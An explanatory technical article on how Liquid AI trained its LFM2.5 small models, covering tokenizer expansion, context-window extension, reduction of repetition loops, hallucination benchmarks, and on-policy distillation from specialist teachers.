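Liquid AI extended the vocabulary of a model it had already trained rather than starting over with a better tokenizer, which would have discarded all the training so far. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company did this for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, and all the paper's measurements come from that model or its predecessor, LFM2-8B-A1B. For LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI says only that it used "the same procedure".

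### Extending the tokenizer in place

The researchers froze the old list of merges and then continued merging on multilingual text, so every new token is a combination of old ones. For example, if the old tokenizer splits the Indonesian word "makanan" (food) into "makan" and "an", a new merge can join them into one token, while "makan" and "an" remain available for other words. The researchers kept 63,151 of the 64,400 old tokens in active use and added 61,866 new ones. The remaining places up to 128,000 are in reserve.

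A more common method trains a separate tokenizer on the new language and adds whatever tokens the old vocabulary lacks. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues found that many tokens added this way can never occur or go unused, and they independently proposed continuing the merges instead. The separate tokenizer had another drawback for Liquid AI because its tokens might not break down into old ones, as the next step requires.

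In the second step, each new token needs an embedding, its list of 2,048 numbers in the vocabulary table. Smith and colleagues used the average of the embeddings of its old pieces:

```
E_new(t) = (E_old(t1) + E_old(t2) + ... + E_old(tN)) / N
```

If the embedding of "makan" starts with 2 and 4 and the embedding of "an" starts with 6 and 0, the embedding of the new token "makanan" starts with their averages, 4 and 2. Adding them would give 8 and 4, and the sum would grow with the number of pieces, which can be as high as 64. Averaging keeps new embeddings about as large as the existing ones. The average is only a starting point, since "makanan" doesn't mean the average of its parts.

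Next, the researchers trained the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, mostly in languages that the old tokenizer had handled badly. They froze everything else, including the embeddings of the tokens that had carried over. Finally, they trained the whole model on 400 billion tokens from a balanced mix of languages.

Liquid AI's published total of 38 trillion training tokens for the 8B model leaves out the 600 billion used to train only the new embeddings. The model was trained on 35 trillion tokens before the vocabulary change, 0.4 trillion in the last step of the change, and 2.4 trillion in later training on longer texts, a sum that rounds to the published total. If the company used stages of the same size for LFM2.5-2.6B and counted them the same way, about 31 trillion of that model's 34 trillion training tokens used the old vocabulary.

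### What the model lost and regained

To see whether the change did any damage, Smith and colleagues ran eight benchmarks at four points. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Tests | Old tokenizer | Right after the change | New embeddings trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 30.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| Mathematics | 54.4 | 49.6 | 54.3 | 57.2 |
| Code | 30.9 | 20.8 | 27.9 | 37.2 |
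| Multilingual | 50.9 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Average of all eight | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

The change lowered scores by 5.8 points on average. Training the new embeddings recovered 4.8 of them, and training the whole model recovered the rest and added 3.6. Smith and colleagues caution that the extra 3.6 points may come only from the additional 400 billion tokens of training. They report no run that gave the old model the same extra training, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have been better with the old vocabulary. The gains were uneven. The score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose by 12.6 points, while the score on GSM-Plus, which alters school problems to test a model's robustness, fell by 3.5.

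The new languages improved the most. On Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages, Vietnamese rose from 35.8% to 47.4% and Hindi from 32.0% to 39.6%, while French and Spanish stayed within a point of their old scores. Random guessing would score 25%, so Hindi remained weak. The test doesn't include Thai, the language whose texts shrank the most.

Two variants of this method failed. In one, the researchers trained all the embeddings in the first stage instead of only the new ones. The model scored 1.8% on HumanEval+, a programming test, instead of 43.9%, and four-fifths of its sample texts fell into repetition. Smith and colleagues suspect that the old embeddings drifted away from the values the frozen layers had been trained on.

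In the other, they used mostly English text in the second stage. The model then scored only 27.0% on MATH500, compared with 61.8% with the balanced mix, although MATH500 is in English. On French mathematics problems, it scored 10.4% instead of 71.6%.

In both cases the score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, was as good as in the successful version. To get a question right, the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. It doesn't have to write a coherent answer, so a developer who relied on these scores would have missed the damage. Such damage would ruin an agent, which has to write reasoning and tool calls in every round.

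### Time per character

With the new vocabulary, Smith and colleagues counted 4.0 times fewer tokens for the same text in Thai, 2.6 times fewer in Vietnamese and 2.4 times fewer in Hindi. The English count was almost the same, with a ratio of 1.01.

However, a larger vocabulary makes each token slower to generate. To choose the next token, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, so the device has to read the whole table from memory each time. Enlarging the table in LFM2-8B-A1B, with nothing else changed, slowed decoding by 7 to 10%, depending on the hardware. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, decoding speed fell from 53 to 48 tokens per second.

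Users notice how fast text appears, so time per character is the better measure. The table shows the time for 1,000 characters of text, calculated from those phone speeds and the characters per token that Liquid AI measured in May.

| Language | Tokenizer | Characters per token | Tokens | Time | Time per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | Old | 0.671 | 1,490 | 28.1 s | 28.1 ms |
| Thai | New | 2.269 | 441 | 9.2 s | 9.2 ms |
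| English | Old | 4.063 | 246 | 4.6 s | 4.6 ms |
| English | New | 4.137 | 242 | 5.0 s | 5.0 ms |

Thai text appears about three times as fast, and English text about 8% more slowly. Smith and colleagues put the Thai speedup on this phone at 3.6 times, because their test text shrank by a factor of 4.0, compared with 3.4 for the text from May. Both Thai speedups are estimates calculated by multiplying two separate measurements, and nobody timed two otherwise identical models writing Thai.

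The slowdown should be smaller for LFM2.5-2.6B than for the 8B model. The extra 128 million parameters in the vocabulary table are about 8.5% of the 1.5 billion that the 8B model reads for each token, but 5% of the 2.57 billion that LFM2-2.6B reads. If decoding time grows in proportion, the 2.6B model should generate English about 4% more slowly per character.

Liquid AI also tried larger vocabularies. In *Tokenizer Expansion*, a shorter account of the method, the company says it stopped at 128K because a 256K vocabulary would have slowed decoding on the phone by up to 37%. The number of tokens needed for text in a given language would have to fall by a factor of almost 1.6, compared with the original tokenizer, to offset that slowdown.

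The new tokenizer also helps with the structured text that agents handle. For a sample of JSON, the format of the tool lists, it needs 11% fewer tokens than the old tokenizer, 17% fewer than Qwen3's and 22% fewer than Gemma 3's. For Hindi, however, Gemma 3's tokenizer, which has twice the vocabulary, needs only half as many tokens as the new one. Comparisons of speed in tokens per second don't account for these differences, because a token from one model can cover more text than a token from another.

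### Extending the context window to 128K

LFM2-2.6B has a context window of 32,768 tokens. Liquid AI extended the window to 128K, first for LFM2.5-8B-A1B and then for LFM2.5-2.6B.

The difficulty lies in how attention layers keep track of position. They use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the 64 numbers in each query and key as 32 pairs. It turns each pair like the hand of a clock, by an angle that grows with the token's position in the text. When the layer compares a query with a key, the difference between their angles reflects the distance between the two tokens. Each pair turns at its own speed, and a setting called the base controls these speeds:

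```
tokens per full turn of pair i = 2π × base^(i/32),   i = 0, 1, ..., 31
```

LFM2-2.6B uses a RoPE base of 1 million, so pair 20 needs about 35,000 tokens for a full turn. It never completes a turn in a 32K window, so each angle corresponds to a single distance. In a 128K window it would complete almost four turns, and a token 40,000 positions back would have nearly the same angle as one 5,000 back. The slower pairs would reach angles that never occurred in training.

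A higher base slows the rotation. With an illustrative base of 10 million, pair 20 would need about 149,000 tokens for a full turn, so it would stay within one turn across the whole window. The model then needs further training on long texts to learn the new spacing. The convolution layers need no such adjustment, since their three weights already encode token order.

Liquid AI published the stages for LFM2.5-8B-A1B. It first trained the model on 2 trillion tokens with a 32K window, focusing on reasoning, mathematics, tool use and longer documents. It then raised the base and trained on another 400 billion tokens with a 128K window, using long documents and long records of many-step tasks.

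Developers leave long texts until late in training partly because they take more computation per token. In LFM2.5-2.6B, comparing tokens with one another would add about 80% to the computation on texts that fill the 128K window, but 2.5% on texts of 4,096 tokens.

LFM2.5-2.6B also had a dedicated 128K phase, but Liquid AI's announcement doesn't give the phase's length or the new base. A larger window doesn't guarantee that the model uses distant text well, and outside tests later examined this. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), the announcement of the last model in the family, also lists a larger vocabulary and context window among that model's improvements, so the company evidently considered both changes useful.

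### The undisclosed data

Liquid AI has not published the mix of data behind the 34 trillion tokens. Its published mix for LFM2-2.6B was about 75% English, 20% other languages and 5% code, from the web and licensed sources. LFM2-8B-A1B used 60% English, 25% other languages and 15% code. The share of other languages probably rose for LFM2.5-2.6B, which supports twice as many languages as its predecessor and whose tokenizer expansion calls for a training stage with balanced multilingual data. The share of code is harder to guess, but knowing it would help explain why the model is weaker at coding than at other tasks.

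For the 2.6B model, Liquid AI also gives no knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training text covers little or nothing. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base*, the card for its smaller January model, gives a cutoff of mid-2024. The 2.6B model may have been trained on newer text, but developers can't tell from its card, so it is safer to give the model a search tool for anything recent.

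## Training against repetition loops and invented answers

Small reasoning models are prone to two failures that can ruin an agent's work. They can fall into a doom loop, repeating the same passage until they reach their length limit, or invent an answer to a factual question instead of declining. Liquid AI worked on both problems in 2026 but has published more about its fixes for other models than about those for LFM2.5-2.6B.

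On a phone generating 30 tokens per second, a model that fills its 131,072-token window with repetition runs for more than an hour without producing a tool call or an answer.

### Why small reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models at different temperatures on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely one.

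All the models looped at low temperature, and the smaller ones looped more often. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers at temperature 0, while the larger model whose answers it was trained on looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts compared with 13% on the easier ones.

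Pipis and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the next step is a real advance 70% of the time and a return to an earlier point 30% of the time. A small model may be unable to distinguish the right advance from four others, so it divides the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back still has 30%, so it is the most likely single step. At temperature 0, the model goes back every time, even though its training examples usually moved forward.

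According to Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, a loop strengthens itself because each repetition pushes the probability of the repeated tokens closer to 1. Raising the temperature then does little to break the loop, and Liquid AI still saw significant looping at 0.67. The company recommends a temperature of 0.1 for LFM2.5-2.6B, which is in the range where loops are most common.

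### The January remedy

Liquid AI first tackled repetition loops in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, described in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*. The company used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers with some randomness and one with none (temperature 0). If any answer looped, the company used a looping one as the worse answer in the pair. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results, and reduced the reward when the model repeated phrases.

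Before supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, 15.74% of its answers contained loops. Fine-tuning reduced this only to 14.98%. DPO then reduced it to 4.32%, and reinforcement learning to 0.36%.

This approach needs a lot of generated text. In the talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Labonne (2026), Liquid AI's head of pre-training, said the DPO stage used roughly a million prompts and six million answers, though the stage also improved answers in other ways. DPO also compares whole answers, so it doesn't identify the token where an answer went wrong.

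### Final Token Preference Optimization

Liquid AI's newer method, Antidoom, trains on that token alone. It adapts Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to repetition loops. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced FTPO to remove clichés from machine-written fiction, such as the name "Elara", which Gemma-3-12B used about 85,000 times as often as human writers did. Paech later wrote Liquid AI's July article on Antidoom.

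Liquid AI first has the model answer difficult prompts at low temperature and searches the answers for loops, which it defines as passages that repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters. It then finds the token where the first repetition begins. That token becomes the rejected token, and up to 20 other tokens that had a high probability at that point become the chosen tokens. Each training example consists of the text before that point, the rejected token and the chosen tokens.

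FTPO works directly on logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. Paech and colleagues define its objective as follows, with r for the rejected token and c for a chosen one:

```
gap(c)    = score(c) - score(r)
weight(c) = (m - gap(c)) / m, kept between 0 and 1

loss = weighted average over c of softplus((m - gap(c)) / t)
     + a × average over r and all c of max(|change| - free, 0)²
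     + b × average over all other tokens of change²
```

The first line of the loss pushes each chosen token's score above the rejected token's by a margin, m. Softplus is a smooth function, near zero for very negative inputs and almost a straight line for positive ones, and t controls how sharply it bends. "Change" is how far a token's score has moved since training began. The second line penalizes the chosen and rejected tokens' scores only when they move beyond a set distance. The third penalizes any change in the scores of the rest of the vocabulary, and a and b set the strength of the two penalties.

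Here is how one pair might develop with a margin of 2, using invented scores:

| Point in training | Score of "Wait" (rejected) | Score of "Since" (chosen) | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 11 | -1 | 1 |
| Partway | 11 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Margin reached | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

At temperature 1, "Wait" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Since" at the start, but "Since" is about 7.4 times as likely by the end. The weight is then zero, so the pair no longer affects training.

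When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled this cut-off while training Gemma-3-12B, the model's writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and its output degenerated into single repeated words. Removing the limit on the chosen and rejected tokens reduced the score to 39.7.

During reinforcement learning of LFM2.5-8B-A1B, Liquid AI had also tried a blunter method, a small reward term that discouraged overuse of restart words such as "Wait". It has not published the formula. Such words can mark a useful check or change of plan, and the company later warned that suppressing them too strongly makes reasoning worse. They also start only a small share of loops. In an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, "Wait" and "Alternatively" together started about 6% of loops, while " the" started 11%. FTPO can target any of these words because it changes a token's score only in contexts like those where the token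 started a loop. The 8B model's training included both the reward term and a preference-training stage of this kind.

### How well it worked

On reasoning-heavy prompts, Antidoom reduced the share of answers with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share fell from 22.9% to 1% at temperature 0. For its own model, Liquid AI generated 20,000 training pairs in about an hour on eight AMD MI325 chips, then trained for one to two hours on one chip.

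The difference matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent writes many replies in each task. If each reply had a 10.2% chance of looping, about 66% of ten-reply runs would contain a loop, compared with about 13% at a 1.4% chance. Most agent steps are easier than Liquid AI's test prompts, so real rates should be lower.

Liquid AI reports that benchmark scores also rose, and attributes the whole gain to the reduction in loops, because the training data contain no new mathematics or code. Consistent with this, the gains were largest at low temperatures, where loops had been most frequent. After training, both models did worse near temperature 1 than at low temperature. Liquid AI suggests that the common advice to run reasoning models at high temperatures may partly reflect loops at low temperatures rather than any benefit from randomness.

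Too much training can create new loops, so Liquid AI stopped training once the chosen tokens scored higher than the rejected one in about 35% of the examples. It sometimes ran a second round to catch loops that started elsewhere.

An outside test found a smaller but still substantial effect. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, Hugging Face user jiguack applied FTPO to Qwen3.5-9B. The user withdrew the first results because 70 of the 100 test problems had also been used to make training pairs. The table shows the new results from August, on 153 mathematics problems, none of which were used to make training pairs, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

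| Setup | Correct answers | Answers with loops |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.10 | 63.4% | 12.4% |
| FTPO | 68.0% | 19.6% or 26.8%, depending on the version |
| FTPO and repetition penalty | 69.9% | 7.2% |

The FTPO runs also used a compressed KV cache, which did not affect the loop rate in jiguack's measurements. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, FTPO reduced the loop rate from 57.5% to 34.0%, still far above the 1% that Liquid AI reported for the 4B model. The two tests used different prompts and limits, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Accuracy alone can hide looping. In 18 of jiguack's 153 runs without FTPO at this limit, the model reached the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens.

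### Did the released model get this training?

Liquid AI has not said whether it used Antidoom to train the finished model. The July article covers only an early checkpoint, and neither the August announcement nor the model card mentions Antidoom or gives a loop rate for the finished model. Both documents list four post-training stages, none of which is a remedy for loops.

The company probably kept this step, since it took only a few hours and worked well. But later training can bring loops back, and much of the later training was distillation. Labonne suspects distillation alone would not remove loops, because it can resemble supervised fine-tuning, which barely reduced them in January.

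The benchmark settings offer some indirect evidence that the model doesn't loop often after training. On two agent benchmarks, τ³-Bench and Claw-Eval, Liquid AI ran its model at temperature 0 with no limit on output, which would suit a model that often loops poorly. It ran the Qwen models at 0.6 because loops hurt their results at 0.

On the model card, Liquid AI also recommends a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In its July article, the company had called this kind of fix "a band-aid solution" that can degrade performance. The usual version divides a positive score by 1.1. If the correct next token has already appeared and has a score of 16, the penalty reduces it to about 14.5, which is lower than the score of a wrong token that has 15 and hasn't appeared yet.

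This could be a particular problem for tool calls, which copy function names and IDs from earlier text. In Transformers, the library used in the card's sample code, the penalty also applies to the prompt, where those names and IDs first appear. The model should still copy them correctly when it scores the right token far above the others, and the gap will usually be much larger than in the example. The card doesn't compare results with and without the penalty.

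jiguack's results support using the penalty even after FTPO. With the 32,000-token limit, adding it roughly halved the remaining loops and made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. But those were mathematics problems, and jiguack's recommended settings apply the penalty only to the last 256 tokens. Developers whose agents copy long identifiers should test both settings.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

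A model can also finish its answer but get the facts wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model has no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

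Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The main measures are:

```
accuracy           = correct / all questions
hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions - correct)
index              = % correct - % incorrect
```

Liquid AI reports the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. The index runs from -100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested, a weakness they acknowledge.

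### Training a model to decline

To make up for a small model's limited knowledge, Liquid AI added a stage of reinforcement learning for LFM2.5-8B-A1B on knowledge questions, with an "avg@k-based" reward. Avg@k is a model's average score over k attempts at the same question. Seven correct answers in eight attempts probably reflects knowledge, whereas a single correct answer is probably luck.

Liquid AI has not published how it turned this average into a reward, but the index's scoring implies when a model should decline to answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1 points on average and declining earns 0, so it should answer only if q is above one half. Training has to teach the model to recognize which questions meet that threshold from a single attempt, since a user won't wait for eight.

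The 8B model's non-hallucination rate rose to 63.47%, from 7.46% for its predecessor. Accuracy also rose, from 7.33% to 8.67%, so the model had not learned to refuse everything. It gave wrong answers to about 33% of the questions, compared with 86% for its predecessor.

The newer model also differed in other ways, including much longer pre-training and reasoning before every answer. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the change. According to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking scored -83 on the index, below the -75 of the 1.2B model without reasoning.

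For LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI trained several specialist teacher models, including one for "knowledge including hallucination control", and then transferred their skills to the final model. The company has not said whether it trained the knowledge teacher with the same avg@k reward.

### The August score

LFM2.5-2.6B scored -29.50 on the index, the best of the five models in Liquid AI's comparison. Its accuracy was 8.13% and its non-hallucination rate 59.04%, which is enough to work out what it did with the questions:

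```
not correct:  100 - 8.13                     = 91.87%
incorrect:    91.87% × (100 - 59.04) / 100   = 37.63%
index:        8.13 - 37.63                   = -29.50
```

The remaining 54.2% were questions that it declined or answered partly correctly. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Index | Correct as a share of correct and incorrect |
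|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% | -29.50 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6.4% | 80.8% | 12.8% | -74.47 | 7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | -49.03 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6% | 71.9% | 10.4% | -54.30 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.3% | 71.7% | 7.0% | -50.43 | 23% |

LFM2.5-2.6B leads because it declines to answer so often. Qwen3.5-9B gave more than two and a half times as many correct answers but almost never declined, so it also gave nearly twice as many wrong ones.

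The last column shows that when LFM2.5-2.6B did answer, it was right less than a fifth of the time, slightly less often than either Qwen model. Its high index therefore doesn't mean that its answers are reliable. The questions are chosen to be hard, so everyday answers should be more accurate, but a confident reply from the model still needs checking.

Liquid AI used the public part of the benchmark, 600 questions that make up 10% of the full set. Sampling so few questions gives the index a standard error of about 2.5 points, far less than the 19.5-point lead over Gemma 4 E4B. The ranking depends more on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the index sets equal to the credit for a correct one. At half that penalty, an alternative Jackson and colleagues suggest, LFM2.5-2.6B would still score higher than Qwen3.5-9B (-10.7 versus -14.6). Qwen3.5-9B would score higher if the penalty were below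 about 0.39 of a point per wrong answer.

### When declining helps an agent

When an agent with a search tool recognizes a gap in its knowledge, it can look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that know little but are good at recognizing what they don't know may therefore be well suited to tool use.

Suppose an agent searches whenever the model would otherwise decline to answer, and 80% of searches lead to the correct answer. If we count partly correct answers as declined, LFM2.5-2.6B would get about 52% of the benchmark's questions right and Qwen3.5-9B about 27%. The larger model would rarely search, because it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

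This advantage disappears if the harness makes the model search for every factual question, because both models' answers would then depend on how well they search and read the results. Searching every time is slower and fills the context window, but it also catches the 37.6% of questions that LFM2.5-2.6B would otherwise answer wrongly. For facts that matter, developers should probably require a search and treat the model's tendency to decline as a backup.

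Search doesn't fully replace knowledge either. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand the terms and acronyms in a question to search for them well. An agent that misreads an acronym may retrieve an accurate page about the wrong subject.

When the device is offline, a model that declines to answer protects the user from a false answer but doesn't give them the right one. That is reasonable for a question about a medicine dose. A user who wants a lead to check later may prefer Qwen3.5-9B, which answers more questions correctly, if their device can run it.

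The benchmark also gives the model no tools or documents, so a good score doesn't show that the model will notice when a tool returns bad data. It failed to notice this for the developer who commented on Liquid AI's Hugging Face article. A harness can catch some bad results by checking the format of each one before the model reads it.

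## Training the model to act as an agent

The base model can only continue text. Liquid AI turned it into an agent in four post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning, training six specialist teachers, distilling those teachers into one model, and reinforcement learning inside real harnesses. Liquid AI's announcement explains what each stage does but gives no formulas or settings. Papers from other laboratories describe the same methods in more detail, including how they work and where they can fail.

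### Supervised fine-tuning

Liquid AI fine-tuned the base model on example answers in two rounds. The first covered every kind of task, and the second focused on agentic tasks, reasoning and tool use.

The two rounds together used about seven times as much data as the fine-tuning of LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Liquid AI also gave more weight to tool use, web search, software engineering and agent traces, which are records of complete runs, including all calls and results. For LFM2-2.6B in 2025, the company used about 5.4 million examples, 10% of them about tool use. It has given no such count for the 2026 model.

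Traces teach the model what to do after correct steps in someone else's run, but rarely what to do after its own mistakes. The last two stages therefore train the model on text it writes itself.

### Six specialist teachers

The checkpoint from the second round was the starting point for six specialist models and for the student model that later learned from them. The specialists cover instruction following, mathematics, code, tool use, long context, and knowledge, which includes declining questions the model can't answer.

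Liquid AI first fine-tuned each specialist again on a data mix weighted towards its domain. It then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. For mathematics, the program can compare the final number with the known answer, and for code it can run a set of tests.

Training one model on every domain would be simpler, but the domains can interfere with each other. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MOPD* by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on instruction following, mathematics and software engineering. They trained a specialist for each domain, then trained a single model on the three domains one after the other, in that order. The single model achieved 98% of the specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where its scores fell during the software engineering training. Mixing all three domains in one run worked better,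 achieving 88% of the specialists' gains on average.

Separate specialists are also easier to manage because each can have its own rewards and settings, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the developers to restart the others. But a phone has room for only one model, so Liquid AI had to combine the six.

### How on-policy distillation works

Liquid AI combined them with multi-domain on-policy distillation (MOPD), which most other developers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed the method in January, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted it.

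The student receives a prompt and writes an answer. The training system sends both to the teacher for that prompt's domain, which computes the probability it would have given to each token in the answer. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if lower. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers rather than from answers written by the teacher.

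Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* likens three training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Training on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each move the beginner makes.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the most common form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

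```
loss = average, over answers y written by the student, of
       the sum over tokens t of [log p_student(y_t) - log p_teacher(y_t)]
```

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Suppose a tool result puts an interview on Monday, but the student writes "Interview on Tuesday". With invented probabilities and one token per word, the sum is:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log student - log teacher |
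|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0.50 | 0.55 | -0.10 |
| on | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Sum | | | 2.90 |

Training uses these numbers with the sign reversed. "Interview" becomes slightly more likely, "on" stays as it is, and "Tuesday" becomes much less likely.

If the student had written "Monday", which it gives a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives 0.98, the last entry would have been -0.49. The student writes "Tuesday" the other 40% of the time, so the average at this position, called the reverse KL divergence, is about 0.9. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the student and the teacher give every token the same probability.

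The largest penalty often falls in the middle of an answer. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. A reward for the final answer alone would have scored all these tokens the same.

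### What distillation costs, and the missing formula

The teacher adds little time because it only processes the student's answers and doesn't generate its own. Ma and colleagues ran their teachers while the student was generating other answers and measured almost no delay. Liquid AI's six teachers should be the same size as the student, so together they would need about 32 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, which fits on one data-centre chip.

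The student also needs fewer examples. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student came close to its teacher in software engineering after about 30,000 examples, whereas mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more in each domain to reach a comparable level. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's scores of 74.4% on the 2024 AIME problems with 1,800 GPU hours of distillation and 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Liquid AI must have saved less, because it first had to train the teachers with reinforcement learning.

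Liquid AI says its teachers give "token-level feedback" but has not published the exact loss. The formula above uses only the token the student chose. A developer can instead compare the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens, or of the whole vocabulary. A 10,000-token answer requires 10,000 teacher probabilities with the chosen token alone, 640,000 with the top 64, and 1.28 billion with all 128,000.

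*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained by seven specialists with the version that needs the least compute. In Ma and colleagues' tests, that version transferred 94% of the specialists' gains, and the top-64 version transferred 91%. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Liang, Qu and colleagues found a much larger difference in the other direction. Their student recovered 91% of the gains when they used the teacher's top 32 tokens plus a combined figure for the rest, but 73% with only the chosen token. Liang, Qu and colleagues' teachers had moved further from the student than Ma and colleagues' teachers had.

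### Why the teachers should stay close to the student

According to Liquid AI, feedback from teachers that branch from the student's own checkpoint guides learning "without destabilizing training". A teacher that reasons very differently from the student gives low probabilities to most of what the student writes, so nearly all the feedback is negative. The student then learns what to avoid without finding a better alternative.

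Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The average divergence per token at the start of training rose from about 0.04 to 0.19. The student had scored 54.5% on the 2026 AIME problems before distillation and 65.3% after distillation from the specialist, but it scored only 51.6% after distillation from the stronger teacher. With the top-64 loss, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the final score was below 1%.

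Li and colleagues found that a teacher's benchmark score is a poor predictor of what the student will learn. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version back into it. The student lost almost all of its gains. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family reduced the student to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Teachers that had additional reinforcement learning did transfer new skills. A useful teacher therefore has to reason like the student and have skills the student lacks. Liquid AI's specialists should meet both conditions, since they share the student's starting point and then received their own training.

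A shared starting point doesn't guarantee that teachers stay close to the student, though. Liang and colleagues trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter checkpoint, each with large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The student shared between 69% and 86% of its 32 most likely tokens with each teacher, and plain MOPD recovered only 30% of the specialists' gains. Ma and colleagues, who trained their specialists with reinforcement learning alone, recovered 94%.

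Like Liang and colleagues, Liquid AI gave its specialists both kinds of training, though it describes the fine-tuning as a single focused round. A commenter on a Hugging Face post by sergiopaniego asked how far a teacher can move from the shared checkpoint before distillation works less well. Liquid AI hasn't published the overlap or divergence for its teachers, so outsiders can't tell which of the two experiments its training resembled more.

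Distant teachers can still work if the developer changes the method. Liang and colleagues started the student from an average of the original checkpoint and all the specialists, then trained it on prompts that a specialist could solve and the student could not. To limit how far the student drifted, they used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher. Without this copy, recovery fell from 91% to 61%.

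The method of averaging the loss mattered just as much. If every token counts equally, domains with long answers dominate training. In Liang and colleagues' data, general reasoning answers had about 5,500 tokens and image perception answers about 1,100, so each reasoning prompt would have had about five times the influence. Giving each domain equal weight avoided this, and a short final round of training on the weakest domain raised recovery to 97%. Answer lengths probably differ across Liquid AI's domains too, since code can take many more tokens than a short formatted reply, but the company hasn't said how it weighted the domains.

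### Copying answers or merging models instead

The developer can combine specialist models more simply by fine-tuning the student on their answers or by merging the specialists' parameters directly.

Merging needs little or no further training. Suppose a parameter is 1.0 in the shared checkpoint, 1.4 in the mathematics specialist and 0.8 in the code specialist. Averaging the two specialists gives 1.1, which may suit neither domain. Task arithmetic, a more flexible method, adds up the specialists' changes (here +0.4 and -0.2) and applies the sum to the shared checkpoint at a chosen strength. Liquid AI had already used merging as the last step in training its LFM2 models.

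The table shows how much of the specialists' average gain each method transferred in the two sets of experiments.

| Method | Ma and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging parameters | 33% | 24% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 82% | 11% |
| Plain MOPD | 94% | 30% |
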